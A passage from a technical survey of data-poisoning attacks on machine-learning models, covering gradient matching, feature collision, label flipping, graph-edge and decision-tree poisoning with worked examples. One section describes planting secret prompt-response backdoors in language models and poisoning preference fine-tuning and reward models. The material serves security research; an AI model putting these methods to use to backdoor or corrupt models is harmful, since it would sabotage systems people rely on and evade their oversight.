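Here $\phi$ is a trained network without its last layer. The second term keeps $p$ looking like $b$, so a human would still give it the base label. When the victim trains a new last layer, the decision boundary has to shift to put $p$ in the base class. Because $t$ lies next to $p$ in feature space, it should end up in the base class too.

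Suppose the network reduces a two-pixel image to the single feature $x_1 + 100x_2$. The target image $(10, 0)$ has a feature of 10. So does the poison $(0, 0.1)$, which looks almost the same as the base image $(0, 0)$. No last layer can separate the poison from the target. But if the victim trains the whole network and the weight on the second pixel drops from 100 to 1, the poison's feature falls to 0.1 and no longer matches the target's.

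Experiments in *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) fit this explanation. They tested the feature-collision objective in the paper's own attack framework, on victims trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training data poisoned. The attack succeeded 53% of the time on a six-layer network but only 1% on a ResNet-18, although the perturbations were also larger for the shallower network. The success rate of a later version of the objective, which uses several poison images around the target, fell from 79% to 4%.

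### Matching gradients

*Witches' Brew* introduced gradient matching, which also targets individual images but works when all the layers train. The simplest way to make a model misclassify an image would be to add that image to the training set with the wrong label. That would be obvious, but the attacker can look for innocuous-looking images that have a similar effect on the model's parameters.

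Let $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ be the loss on the target image under the attacker's label, and let $a$ be its gradient at the current parameters. The victim takes a training step $w' = w - \eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss on all the training data. If the curvature of $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ is at most $K$, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}(w') \le \mathcal{L}_{adv}(w) - \eta\, a^{\top}g + \frac{K\eta^2}{2}\|g\|^2.$$

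The attacker's loss therefore falls whenever $a^{\top}g$ is positive and the step is small enough, specifically when $\eta < 2a^{\top}g / (K\|g\|^2)$. Poison can raise $a^{\top}g$ by having a gradient $g_p$ that points the same way as $a$. Geiping and colleagues maximise the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\frac{a^{\top}g_p}{\|a\|\,\|g_p\|},$$

because the lengths of the gradients vary greatly during training. The attacker evaluates this at the parameters of one network trained on clean data.

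If the full training gradient stays aligned with the attacker's gradient $a$ at every step, and the steps are small enough, the victim's parameters provably approach a stationary point of the attacker's loss. (The step-size condition printed in the paper inverts the ratio of the two gradients' lengths.) The attack does not enforce this alignment throughout training. It aligns the gradients at only one of the many sets of parameters the victim passes through, and it aligns only the poison's gradient, which the gradient from the other 99% of the data may outweigh.

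In the running example, two poison points can have the same effect on the first training step but different effects by the end of training. Suppose the attacker wants a lower weight and evaluates poison at the clean model, $w = 0.5$. The poison's slope there is $x^2 + 2x$, which equals 3 at both $x = 1$ and $x = -3$, so any objective that depends only on the gradient at the clean model gives the two points the same score. One training step of size 0.01 takes the weight to 0.47 in either case. By the end of training, however, the point at $x = 1$ has lowered the weight to 0, while the point at $x = -3$ has lowered it only to 0.364, because its slope reaches zero at $w = 1/3$. The clean losses are 1.00 and 0.405, respectively.

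In the deep networks that Geiping and colleagues tested, alignment lasted better than this. Its average stayed positive throughout a ResNet-18's training with poison and turned negative without it. With 1% poison, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison's short unrolling. Each figure comes from ten target images and eight victims per image. The attack also used random restarts and simulated the victim's data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images). Without that simulation, it succeeded only about a third of the time against victims who used augmentation, so the better objective may not explain the whole advantage over MetaPoison.

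Gradient matching also made it practical to poison large datasets. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues used it to poison ImageNet in under four GPU hours, and estimated that MetaPoison would need more than 500 GPU days. Their attack changed only 0.05% of the images and succeeded 80% of the time on a ResNet-18. He and colleagues retested gradient matching on CIFAR-10 and found lower success rates.

### Replacing the learner with a kernel

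Another way to avoid retraining is to swap the neural network for a learner with an explicit solution. Neural tangent generalisation attacks, proposed by Yuan and Wu, rely on the theory of extremely wide networks. The neural tangent kernel measures the similarity of two inputs by how similarly the network's outputs on them respond to parameter changes:

$$K(x, x') = \mathbb{E}_w\big[\nabla_w f(x, w)^{\top}\, \nabla_w f(x', w)\big].$$

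As the layers become infinitely wide, this kernel stops changing during training. With squared error, the average prediction on validation data $V$ after training on data $D$ for time $t$ is then

$$\bar f(V) = K_{VD}\, K_{DD}^{-1}\left(I - e^{-tK_{DD}}\right) Y_D.$$

$K_{DD}$ contains the kernel values between training points, $K_{VD}$ those between validation and training points, and $Y_D$ the training labels. The attacker can differentiate this formula directly with respect to the training images, which keeps the true objective and replaces only the learner.

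The approximation is exact for a linear model $y = wx$, whose kernel $xx'$ doesn't depend on $w$, but it fails for the two-weight network $y = w_1w_2x$, whose kernel is $(w_1^2 + w_2^2)\,xx'$. If both weights start at 0.1 and training takes their product to 2, the kernel grows by a factor of 200. Real networks of moderate width also change their features as they train. The kernel matrix's size is also a problem, since it has 2.5 billion entries for 50,000 images.

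In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) reviewed the method and ran their own tests. The method is mainly used to protect images from unauthorised training by slightly altering all of them, so that a model trained on them does badly on normal images. They found that several newer attacks work better, and that image transformations or adversarial training, in which the victim trains on deliberately perturbed images, weaken the protection. The altered images are also linearly separable by class, which suggests that networks learn a simple pattern in the perturbations instead of the content of the images. If so, the attack's success is weak evidence of how well the kernel predicts real training.

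### Adversarial examples as poison

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to fool a model that has already finished training. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, used such inputs as training data. They trained a network on clean data, froze its parameters $w_c$, and perturbed each image to raise the frozen network's loss:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \sum_i \ell\big((x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i),\, w_c\big).$$

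This objective does not involve the model that the victim will train. Fowl and colleagues argue that it works because the perturbation adds features of another class, so training on the image with its original label resembles training on a mislabelled image. To test this, they relabelled the poisoned images with the frozen network's wrong predictions. Models trained on the relabelled data did almost as well on normal images as models trained on clean data.

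On CIFAR-10, perturbations of at most 8 out of 255 lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.6% to 6.3%, below the 10% that guessing would give. Random noise of the same size lowered it to 90.5%, and an indiscriminate version of gradient matching to 53.7%. On ImageNet, a version that pushed every image toward a specific wrong class lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 1.5%.

These attacks altered every training image. When only some images were poisoned, the victim did about as well as if those images had been missing. The results therefore aren't comparable with those of attacks that use 1% or 3% poison. An attacker who controls all the data has no clean gradient to cancel. The victim's response matters much more when the budget is small, as Lu and colleagues' test of TGDA with a frozen model showed.

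The running example has a similar limit. The clean model's loss on the poison point is $(0.5x+1)^2$, which is largest at $x = 3$, and this is almost the best attack. If the attacker could place the point as far out as 100, maximizing the same loss would give $x = 100$. The trained weight would then be $-0.01$ and the clean loss 1.02, well below the 1.40 at $x = 2.73$.

### Surrogate models and transfer

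An attack can replace the attacker's goal with a surrogate objective, the victim's network with a surrogate model, or both. MetaPoison keeps a truncated form of the true objective but computes it on surrogate models. The KKT attack uses a surrogate objective on the victim's own type of model. Gradient matching and adversarial poisoning usually use both surrogates, so when they fail on an unfamiliar network, either the objective or the model may be the cause.

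Feature collision is especially sensitive to the choice of model, since two networks rarely have the same features. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) proposes colliding features in several networks at once, normalising the distances so that no single network dominates. Related attacks surround the target with poison images in feature space, so that a classifier that assigns all of them to one class is likely to assign the target to it too. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), such methods transfer better but typically need more complex optimisation, substitute data or more knowledge of the victim's model.

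Geiping and colleagues tested transfer on a public benchmark in which victim models are trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training data poisoned. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against each model design.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Gradient matching, one ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Gradient matching, two networks of each design | 49% | 38% | 35% |

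Poison computed on a ResNet-18 worked on the fairly similar MobileNet-V2 but mostly failed on VGG11. Adding VGG11 networks to the surrogates fixed this without hurting the other results, which shows that the problem was the choice of surrogate and that the objective was adequate for VGG11. This test doesn't cover victims whose architecture is missing from the surrogates.

Adversarial poisoning transferred much more easily. Poison made using a ResNet-18 lowered the accuracy of four other network designs to between 6% and 11%. An attacker who alters the whole dataset can put the same misleading features in thousands of images, and any network that learns from them will probably pick those features up. Moving a single image across a decision boundary depends more on the details of the network.

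### Language and vision-language models

Since 2025, researchers have used the same surrogates on larger models. *Winter Soldier* (2025) applies gradient matching to language-model pretraining. The attacker wants a model to learn a secret response to a secret prompt, even though neither appears in the poisoned samples. To do this, the attacker uses other text whose gradient, on a pretrained model, resembles the gradient of the secret pair.

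Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, attack vision-language models during direct preference optimisation, a kind of fine-tuning in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. The attacker changes some of the images imperceptibly and leaves the text and preference labels correct. Jian and Yang approximate fine-tuning by a single gradient step, which leads to the gradient-matching objective derived above. They also rank candidate poison by its estimated effect on that step, and prove that the ranking selects the best set to first order.

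The one-step approximation is easier to defend here than for a network trained from scratch, because the victim starts from public weights. The attacker can compute the gradients at the exact starting point, though fine-tuning then moves the weights away from it. Jian and Yang report a best success rate of 98% with 2% poisoned data, and some transfer between models.

*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) uses feature collision against reward models, which score generated images by predicted human preference. The attack alters an image so that it lies close to a different image in the reward model's feature space, and honest annotators then supply the preference label. The attacker needs them to prefer the altered image to a deliberately inferior one, and in a blind test annotators did so in 92% of pairs. As with the image classifiers, the collision should last only while the features stay roughly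 fixed, so a reward model is probably more vulnerable if only its final layers are trained than if all its layers are.

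## What if the poisoned data must be discrete?

Many kinds of data don't allow the small changes that gradient attacks make. An email's label is spam or not spam, a house is in one neighbourhood or another, and one paper either cites another or doesn't. The attacker has to jump between allowed values, but can use a gradient to predict only the effect of small changes.

Suppose the poison point in the original running example can only be at −3, 0 or 1. It starts at $x = 0$, where the clean loss is 0.25 and rises at a rate of 0.5. Extending that slope to −3 gives a predicted loss of $0.25 - 3 \times 0.5 = -1.25$, which is impossible for a squared error. The true loss there is 0.405, so the jump would help the attacker. Extending the slope to 1 gives a predicted loss of 0.75, but the true loss is 1.00.

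An attacker who ranked the jumps by these estimates would correctly choose 1. But if −3 and 0 were the only options, the attacker would stay at 0 and miss the better attack at −3. A search that started at −3 would wrongly stay there, because the slope at that point is −0.14, which gives a predicted loss of −0.14 at 1.

With three options, the attacker can train a model on each. This quickly becomes impossible, since there are about $5 \times 10^{20}$ ways to flip 20 labels out of 100.

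### Relaxing and rounding

One workaround is to treat the data as continuous, run an ordinary gradient search, and round the result to the nearest allowed value. In the example, a search from 0 ends at 2.73 and rounds to 1, which is the best of the three options. But rounding can fail because the nearest allowed value may not be the most harmful one. If the allowed values were 0 and 6, the search would again end at 2.73, which rounds to 0 and does no damage, although a point at 6 would raise the loss to 1.28.

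Categorical features are even harder to round. Regression software usually uses one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column, with a 1 for the category a record belongs to and a 0 for the others. A relaxed search can return a house that is 60% in one neighbourhood and 40% in another, but a real record would place it in only one.

### Categories as a mixed-integer program

Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features*, wrote the one-hot rule into the attacker's problem. For each poison record and each feature with $n$ categories, they require

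$$b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_n = 1, \qquad b_i \in \{0, 1\}.$$

In optimisation software, this is called a special ordered set of type 1 (SOS-1), a group of variables of which at most one can be nonzero. The attacker chooses these variables and the numerical features to maximise the mean squared error on the clean training data. The poison records' responses stay fixed.

The learner is ridge regression, which has a squared penalty like the one in the running example. It has only one solution, the point where the slope of the training loss is zero, so an equation setting that slope to zero can replace the inner problem. The result is a mixed-integer program, which has both whole-number and continuous variables. This program is hard to solve because the equation multiplies unknown features by unknown weights, as in the term $x^2w$ in the running example. Solvers handle such products by enclosing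 them between simpler functions, which requires limits on every variable.

Ridge regression sets no explicit limits on its weights, but the penalty keeps them from growing too large. If the learner minimises the sum of squared errors plus $\lambda\|w\|^2$, and $y$ contains all the responses, then

$$\|w\| \le \frac{\|y\|}{2\sqrt{\lambda}}.$$

In the running example this gives 0.71, and the largest weight that any poison position produces is 0.683.

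Guedes-Ayala and colleagues published a different bound, which does not always hold. It contains the factor $\sigma/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$, where the proof takes $\sigma$ to be the smallest singular value of the clean data, a measure of how much the data vary in their weakest direction. With two or more categorical features, $\sigma$ is zero because each feature's columns add up to 1 in every record, so the published bound would force every weight to be zero. The theorem itself calls $\sigma$ the largest singular value, but that version can fail too. The factor never exceeds $1/(2\sqrt{\lambda})$, which gives the safe bound above. The reported damage comes from refitted models, so the mistake doesn't inflate it, but bounds that are too tight can make a solver miss strong attacks.

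Gurobi, a commercial solver, found the optimum only for toy versions of the problem with one poison record and at most two features of each type. In the full problem on the dataset with more numerical features, 24 poison records with 19 categorical features each have at least $2^{456}$ combinations of categories.

Guedes-Ayala and colleagues therefore used a heuristic. It first improves the numerical features with a local solver, one batch of poison records at a time. Then, for each poison record, it selects either the categories with the largest fitted weights, which raise the prediction, or those with the smallest, which lower it. It uses whichever set moves the prediction further from the record's response, since a record with a large error has a strong effect on the fit. It keeps the change only if the clean error rises, refits the model, and moves on to the next record. At the end it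 improves the numerical features again.

They tested the new attack on house prices, with 35 numerical and 19 categorical features, and on healthcare data, with 3 numerical and 38 categorical features. Each training set had 300 clean records. The baseline was an earlier attack by Şuvak and colleagues, who had tried relaxing and rounding the categories, found no improvement, and left them fixed. The table shows how much more training error the new attack caused than the baseline. A separate comparison in the table shows the gain from the new way of batching the numerical features alone.

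| Poison share | House prices, full attack | House prices, batching alone | Healthcare, full attack | Healthcare, batching alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6.9% | 4.8% | 4.2% | 0.03% |
| 8% | 8.8% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 20% | 4.9% | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.01% |

When only a little of the house-price data is poisoned, most of the gain seems to come from better numerical features. On the healthcare data, nearly all of it comes from the rest of the attack, mainly the categories. Gains on unseen data were similar. With a weaker penalty, the full attack's advantage on house prices grew to between 22% and 36%, so the usual penalty was probably hiding much of the potential damage. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how close their attacks are to optimal.

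### Graph edges and greedy gradient scores

A graph neural network classifies each node in a graph using the features of that node and its neighbours. In a citation graph, the nodes are papers, the edges are citations and the classes are topics. A matrix describes the graph, with $a_{uv} = 1$ if nodes $u$ and $v$ are linked and 0 otherwise. An attacker who adds or removes an edge flips an entry of this matrix.

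Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, let the entries be continuous only while computing the hypergradient, which they get by unrolling 100 training steps of a simple surrogate model. Each possible flip then receives the score

$$S(u,v) = (1 - 2a_{uv})\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial a_{uv}}.$$

The factor in brackets is $+1$ for adding an edge and $-1$ for removing one. The attack makes the flip with the highest score, retrains the surrogate from new random weights, and repeats until the budget runs out. Each flip adds or removes a whole edge, so nothing needs rounding.

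Cora-ML, one of the citation networks in the experiments, has 2,810 papers and so about 3.9 million possible edges. One hypergradient scores every possible flip, whereas testing the flips directly would take a separate training run for each.

The attacker knew the graph, the node features and the labels of 10% of the nodes, but not the victim's design. For the other nodes, the attack used labels predicted by the surrogate. The attack could not isolate any node and had to keep the distribution of the number of edges per node almost unchanged. The table shows the percentage of unlabelled nodes that a standard graph convolutional network misclassified after the attacker changed 5% of the edges.

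| Network | Clean | Random changes guided by class | Gradient with trained weights held fixed | Full hypergradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML (papers) | 16.6 | 18.0 | 17.2 | 24.5 |
| Citeseer (papers) | 28.5 | 28.9 | 28.3 | 34.6 |
| PolBlogs (political blogs) | 6.4 | 11.2 | 7.8 | 22.5 |

The random attack removed edges within classes and added edges between them. It did much less damage than the hypergradient, even though it had access to all the true labels. The gradient that left out the effect of retraining also did much less damage than the hypergradient, even though edges also affect a graph network's predictions directly.

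Another test confirms that most of the harm comes through training. Zügner and Günnemann changed 25% of the edges in Cora-ML. A model trained on the clean graph was 85% accurate on that graph and 83% accurate on the poisoned one. A model trained on the poisoned graph classified only about half the nodes correctly, even on the clean graph. They also found that unrolling only 10 training steps could make the attack much weaker, which is consistent with truncation bias.

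### How reliable are the scores?

The score assumes that the slope stays the same while an entry goes from 0 to 1. In *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) plotted the slope for several edges and found that it changed along the way. They replaced the single slope with an average of the slopes at five values of the entry, from 0.2 to 1.

The average slope over a jump, multiplied by the jump's length, gives the exact change in the objective. In the running example, averaging the slope at five evenly spaced points from −0.6 to −3 predicts a loss of 0.56 at −3. That is too high, but it is above 0.25, unlike the original estimate of −1.25. But this calculation retrains the model at each point, and a single retraining at −3 would have given the exact answer. Liu and colleagues save time by keeping the trained weights fixed while they vary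 the entry, so their average ignores how the learner's response would change.

They also compute the average only for the 64 flips with the highest ordinary scores, so they never compute it for a flip whose ordinary score is far too low, such as the jump to −3.

The scores also depend on the surrogate's random starting weights. Liu and colleagues retrained a surrogate 500 times and compared two edges, whose gradients averaged about 0.007 and 0.004. The edge with the higher average was the better one to attack, but the two distributions overlapped, so a single run could rank the edges in the wrong order. To make the ranking more stable, they added a sum of gradients from earlier rounds, with older rounds counting for less, and averaged over copies of the graph with slight noise in the node features.

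On four networks with 5% of edges changed, Zügner and Günnemann's attack lowered a graph convolutional network's accuracy by 6 to 20 percentage points, and the corrected attack by 8 to 24. Without the average over the jump, the corrected attack lowered accuracy by about one point less on each network. Against a second type of victim, the corrections helped less, and on one network the original attack did better. The crude slope therefore seems to account for most of the drop in accuracy in these experiments, although nobody has compared either attack with the best possible set of flips.

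*Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (2024) finds that the hypergradient is also biased toward the labelled training nodes. Reducing this bias made the attack stronger.

### Which labels to flip

With two classes, each label has only one other value, so the attacker only has to choose which labels to flip. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, did this without gradients. At each step, their attack flips each remaining label in turn, retrains the model each time, and keeps the flip that most increases the validation loss. Choosing 20 labels out of 100 this way takes 1,810 training runs.

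Flipping 20% of the labels raised a linear classifier's error by a factor of 2.8 on breast-cancer data, 6.0 on handwritten digits and 4.5 on spam. Paudice and colleagues didn't compare the attack with random flips or another method, so these figures don't show how much of the increase came from choosing the labels carefully.

Retraining scores a single flip exactly, but a greedy search can still fail because flips interact. For example, a learner that fits $y = wx$ with the penalty $w^2$ to the points $(2, 1)$, $(2, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ gets a slope of 0.3. The attacker may flip two labels and wants to increase the squared error at the validation point $(1, 0.1)$.

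| Flipped labels | Fitted slope | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| First | −0.1 | 0.04 |
| First and third | 0.1 | 0 |
| First and second | −0.5 | 0.36 |

The greedy search flips the third label first, because no other single flip increases the loss. Flipping either of the other two labels next makes the prediction perfect. The best pair to flip is those other two labels, even though flipping either one alone doesn't increase the loss.

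Relaxing the labels to any value between −1 and 1 doesn't help. Gradient ascent raises the third label to 1 and stops there, with a loss of 0.16. This is already a whole flip, so rounding doesn't cause the failure. In ridge regression with fixed features, the trained weights are a linear function of the labels, so the squared validation error is a convex function of them. A convex function on an interval is always highest at one of the ends. The same argument works for many labels with a limit on the number of flips, so the relaxed problem always has a best solution made of whole flips, but gradient ascent can still stop at a worse set of flips.

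Greedy selection is optimal when the effects of the flips are additive. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) describes a case where sorting labels by their effect on a test prediction gives the provably smallest set of flips that changes that prediction.

*Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022) compares relaxation with a discrete search. The relaxation treats labels as continuous and uses gradient ascent, computing the gradient by differentiating the SVM's KKT conditions. At regular intervals, it turns the labels that have moved furthest into actual flips. The discrete search keeps a few candidate sets of flips, changes them at random, and retrains the SVM to see which changes do the most harm.

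They tested these and two other attacks on five datasets with 500 training examples each. With 20% of the labels flipped, the four attacks raised the error to almost 50%, while random flips and simple rules based on distance from the boundary barely reached 30%. The discrete search did best overall but took much longer, and faster methods matched it on some datasets.

Preference labels allow a different shortcut. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies direct preference optimisation. Flipping a label there swaps the preferred answer and changes the gradient of the training loss by a fixed vector that doesn't depend on the model's parameters. An attacker with a target model therefore needs a set of flips whose vectors cancel the gradient at the target:

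$$Vu + g^{\dagger} = 0, \qquad u \in \{0,1\}^n.$$

The columns of $V$ are the vectors for the possible flips, $u$ marks the chosen ones, and $g^{\dagger}$ is the gradient to cancel. This is the KKT attack from the previous section, restricted to a fixed set of contributions. The training loss is strongly convex, as that attack's guarantee requires. Whole flips rarely cancel the gradient exactly, so the paper also counts an attack as approximately successful if the remaining gradient is small.

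The problem is harder for an attacker who intercepts and flips labels during training, because each flip affects every later step. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) replaces the full problem with a separate goal for each step, based on the direction of that step's gradient. This greedy approach can miss flips that help the attacker only in later steps.

### How many copies of each example?

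Choosing a training set from existing examples is also a discrete problem, because an example can appear zero times, once or twice, but not 1.3 times. Engstrom and colleagues made these counts differentiable by giving every candidate example a small extra weight at one training step. If the normal loss at step $k$ is $\ell_k(w)$, they replace it with

$$\ell_k(w) + \sum_i z_i\,\ell(x_i, w),$$

and set every $z_i$ to zero. Training is exactly as before, but the hypergradient with respect to $z_i$ now estimates the effect of adding a tiny amount of example $i$. They use only its sign. For a random subset of the examples, they raise or lower the count by one, then retrain and repeat.

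For the running example, the table compares two predictions of the clean loss, one from moving the poison point away from 0 and one from gradually adding a point at its final position. For simplicity, we assume the extra weight applies throughout training.

| Poison position | Predicted by moving the point | Predicted by adding weight | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1.25 | 1.00 | 0.405 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
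| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adding weight correctly predicts that a point at −3 does harm, because the calculation uses the loss at −3 instead of extrapolating from 0. But like gradient matching, it can't distinguish −3 from 1, because it uses the poison's gradient only at the clean model.

Engstrom and colleagues used this method to select helpful data, not to poison. In the language-model fine-tuning mentioned earlier, training on the selected data gave 42.5% accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 41.2% for training on all the data. They saw signs of overfitting, which isn't surprising because the search adjusted about 270,000 counts to reduce the loss on a handful of examples.

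### Words

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector called an embedding. Gradient-guided word replacement uses the gradient $g$ of the attacker's objective with respect to the current word's embedding $e$. The estimated effect of switching to a word with embedding $e'$ is

$$g^{\top}(e' - e).$$

One gradient therefore gives an estimated score for every word in the vocabulary. The search tests a shortlist of the highest-scoring words on the actual objective, keeps the best, and moves to another position. Testing rules out words that the gradient overrated, but the search can still miss good words whose scores were too low for the shortlist. For poisoning, testing on the true nested objective would also require retraining the model for every candidate, so attackers need a surrogate objective. The resulting text may also not make sense, which makes it easier to filter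 out.

*Winter Soldier* uses relaxation instead. It gives each position in the poison text a probability distribution over the vocabulary and adjusts these distributions so that the poison's gradient matches that of the secret prompt and response. It samples from them with the Gumbel-Softmax trick, which adds random noise to the words' scores and produces a differentiable mixture that can be close to a single word. The final text needs one actual word at each position, so its gradient may differ from the mixture's.

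*Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write the training examples, which avoids differentiating through words. Each example is rewarded according to its predicted effect on a chosen property of the trained model, computed with Engstrom and colleagues' hypergradients. The text is discrete throughout and needs no rounding, but the reward is based on a small change in an example's weight, so it can misjudge the effect of adding the whole example.

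## Can an attacker do without gradients or the nested problem?

An attacker who can't differentiate through training can still train the model on a candidate poison and measure the damage. Greedy label flipping works this way. The same approach works for continuous features, but it can require a very large number of training runs.

### Estimating a gradient from training runs

In the running example, suppose the attacker trains once with the poison at $x = 1$ and once at $x = 1.01$. The clean loss rises from 1 to 1.0066, and dividing the increase by the step gives a slope of 0.66, close to the true 2/3. This estimate is called a finite difference, and methods that use only function values are called zeroth-order methods.

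A finite difference can also detect a change in damage beyond a flat stretch if its step is long enough. In the one-weight SVM, a gradient search from 0.3 never moves. A finite difference with a step of 0.4 compares no damage at 0.3 with damage of 0.4 at 0.7, so the search moves right, which is the correct direction. From $-1$, the same step is too short to detect any change. Shortening the step makes the estimate of the slope more local but amplifies noise. If random starting weights change the loss by 0.01 between runs, a step of 0.01 can put the slope off by 1.

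With $d$ poison coordinates, a difference along each one takes $d$ extra training runs. The attacker can instead try $q$ random directions $u_i$ of length one and combine the results:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{d\,\big[F(x+\mu u_i) - F(x)\big]}{\mu}\,u_i.$$

The estimate includes the factor $d$ because a random direction captures, on average, only $1/d$ of the gradient's squared length. For small $\mu$ the estimate is right on average, but its squared error is about $(d-1)/q$ times the gradient's squared length. The table applies this to the spam attack with 57 features per poison point.

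| Method | Training runs per update, 1 point | Training runs per update, 276 points |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit differentiation | 1 | 1 |
| One difference per coordinate | 58 | 15,733 |
| Five random directions | 6 (error 3.3 times the gradient) | 6 (error 56 times the gradient) |

If training took one second, a single accurate update for 276 points would take more than four hours. Taking many noisy updates instead doesn't solve this problem. When the curvature is equal in all directions, the best step along a random direction gives, on average, $1/d$ of the improvement from the best step along the gradient.

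### Avoiding the training runs

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients*, avoid retraining by changing the attacker's goal. Their method, ZO-Min-Max, makes the *training* loss as high as possible after the learner has done its best to lower it:

$$\max_x \min_w \mathcal{L}(x, w).$$

The attacker now maximizes the same function $\mathcal{L}$ that the learner minimizes. At the learner's optimum, a small change in $w$ doesn't affect $\mathcal{L}$ to first order, so the attacker no longer needs the derivative of the solution map. ZO-Min-Max alternates between updating the poison and updating the model, using an estimated gradient for each step.

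In the running example, the lowest training loss the learner can reach is $2 - (x-1)^2/(2+x^2)$, which peaks at $x = 1$, where the two points contradict each other completely. The clean loss there is 1.00, compared with 1.40 for the most damaging attack. But a search for the highest training loss reaches $x = 1$ even when it starts from $x = -1$, while following the true objective from that start led to a clean loss of only 0.405.

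Liu and colleagues attacked a logistic regression by adding the same perturbation to 15% of its training examples, which keeps $d$ small. With five random directions per estimate and 50,000 iterations, test accuracy fell from 94% to below 70%, about as far as it fell with true gradients. The convergence theorem requires a strongly convex learner and guarantees only that the search gets close to a stationary point, with a remaining error that grows with $d/q$.

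The method is presented as an attack on a system whose training objective and clean data are unknown to the attacker. But the attacker would still need to obtain the training loss for any poison and model parameters they choose, and few systems would reveal that to an outsider.

Another way to save training runs is to train a generator, a network that produces poison points. Zhao and colleagues report that Yang and colleagues used an autoencoder for this but still retrained the victim's model at every iteration. *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues, 2019) trains three networks side by side. A classifier learns from clean and poisoned data, a discriminator learns to tell the two apart, and a generator is trained to raise the losses of both. The method, pGAN, needs no full retraining, and the finished generator can produce as many points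 as the attacker wants.

pGAN still uses gradients, and its generator also raises the classifier's loss on the poison instead of on clean data. A weight $\alpha$ sets how much the generator cares about avoiding detection. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe the version with $\alpha = 0$, which ignores detection, as a suboptimal approximation of the earlier nested attacks.

### Evolutionary search

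An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, selects the better ones, changes and recombines them at random, and repeats. It needs only a score for each candidate, so it can handle words, programs and other discrete objects. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of these algorithms in attacks and defences.

A population can also escape a weak local maximum. In the running example, a candidate stuck at $-3$ scores lower than any new candidate to the right of 0.25, and a uniformly random draw lands there 46% of the time. Such draws become rarer as the number of coordinates grows, and random search did much worse than a gradient attack on the elastic net with its 100 responses.

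Many of the attacks in the survey target models that are already trained, where scoring a candidate takes one query. Scoring a candidate set of poison takes a full training run, so evolving a population of 50 for 100 generations takes 5,000 training runs. Dong and colleagues describe two ways to reduce this kind of computation. A learned model can predict the scores, or a less accurate evaluation can screen candidates before the full one. Both bring back the risk that the search exploits errors in the approximation.

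### Decision trees

For some learners, evaluation is the natural choice because they have no useful gradient. A decision tree classifies an example by applying a series of tests, such as whether a feature is below some threshold. At each node, training picks the test that best separates the classes.

Suppose a decision tree with a single split is trained on six points at positions 1 to 6, with the first three labelled minus and the rest plus. It splits between 3 and 4. Flipping the label at 1 or at 2 alone doesn't change its predictions, because most labels on the left are still minus. Flipping both makes the tree predict plus everywhere. An attacker therefore learns very little from trying small changes.

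Strictly speaking, poisoning a decision tree is the same nested problem as before, and only the gradient methods for solving it fail. Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024) conclude in *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* that the usual nested formulation doesn't apply to trees. Their attack, Timber, flips labels greedily. With 5,000 training examples and 500 flips, the plain greedy method would grow up to 2.5 million trees.

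Timber speeds this up by regrowing only part of each tree. One flipped label rarely changes the question at the top, because that question depends on all the data. For each node, Timber records which examples could change labels without affecting the choice of question. When it tests a flip, it follows the example down to the first node where the question might change and retrains only from there. It chooses exactly the same flips as the plain greedy method. A faster version starts with the examples that need the least retraining and accepts the first flip that lowers accuracy.

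Calzavara and colleagues attacked random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, by flipping 10% of the training labels. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

| Dataset | Clean F1 | Timber | Faster version | Plain greedy time | Timber time | Faster version time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.34 | over 10 hours | 1 h 41 min | 29 min |
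| Wine | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 3 h 21 min | 2 h 59 min | 1 h 15 min |
| Spambase | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 6 h 55 min | 3 h 7 min | 15 min |
| Breast cancer | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 3 min | 3 min | 37 s |

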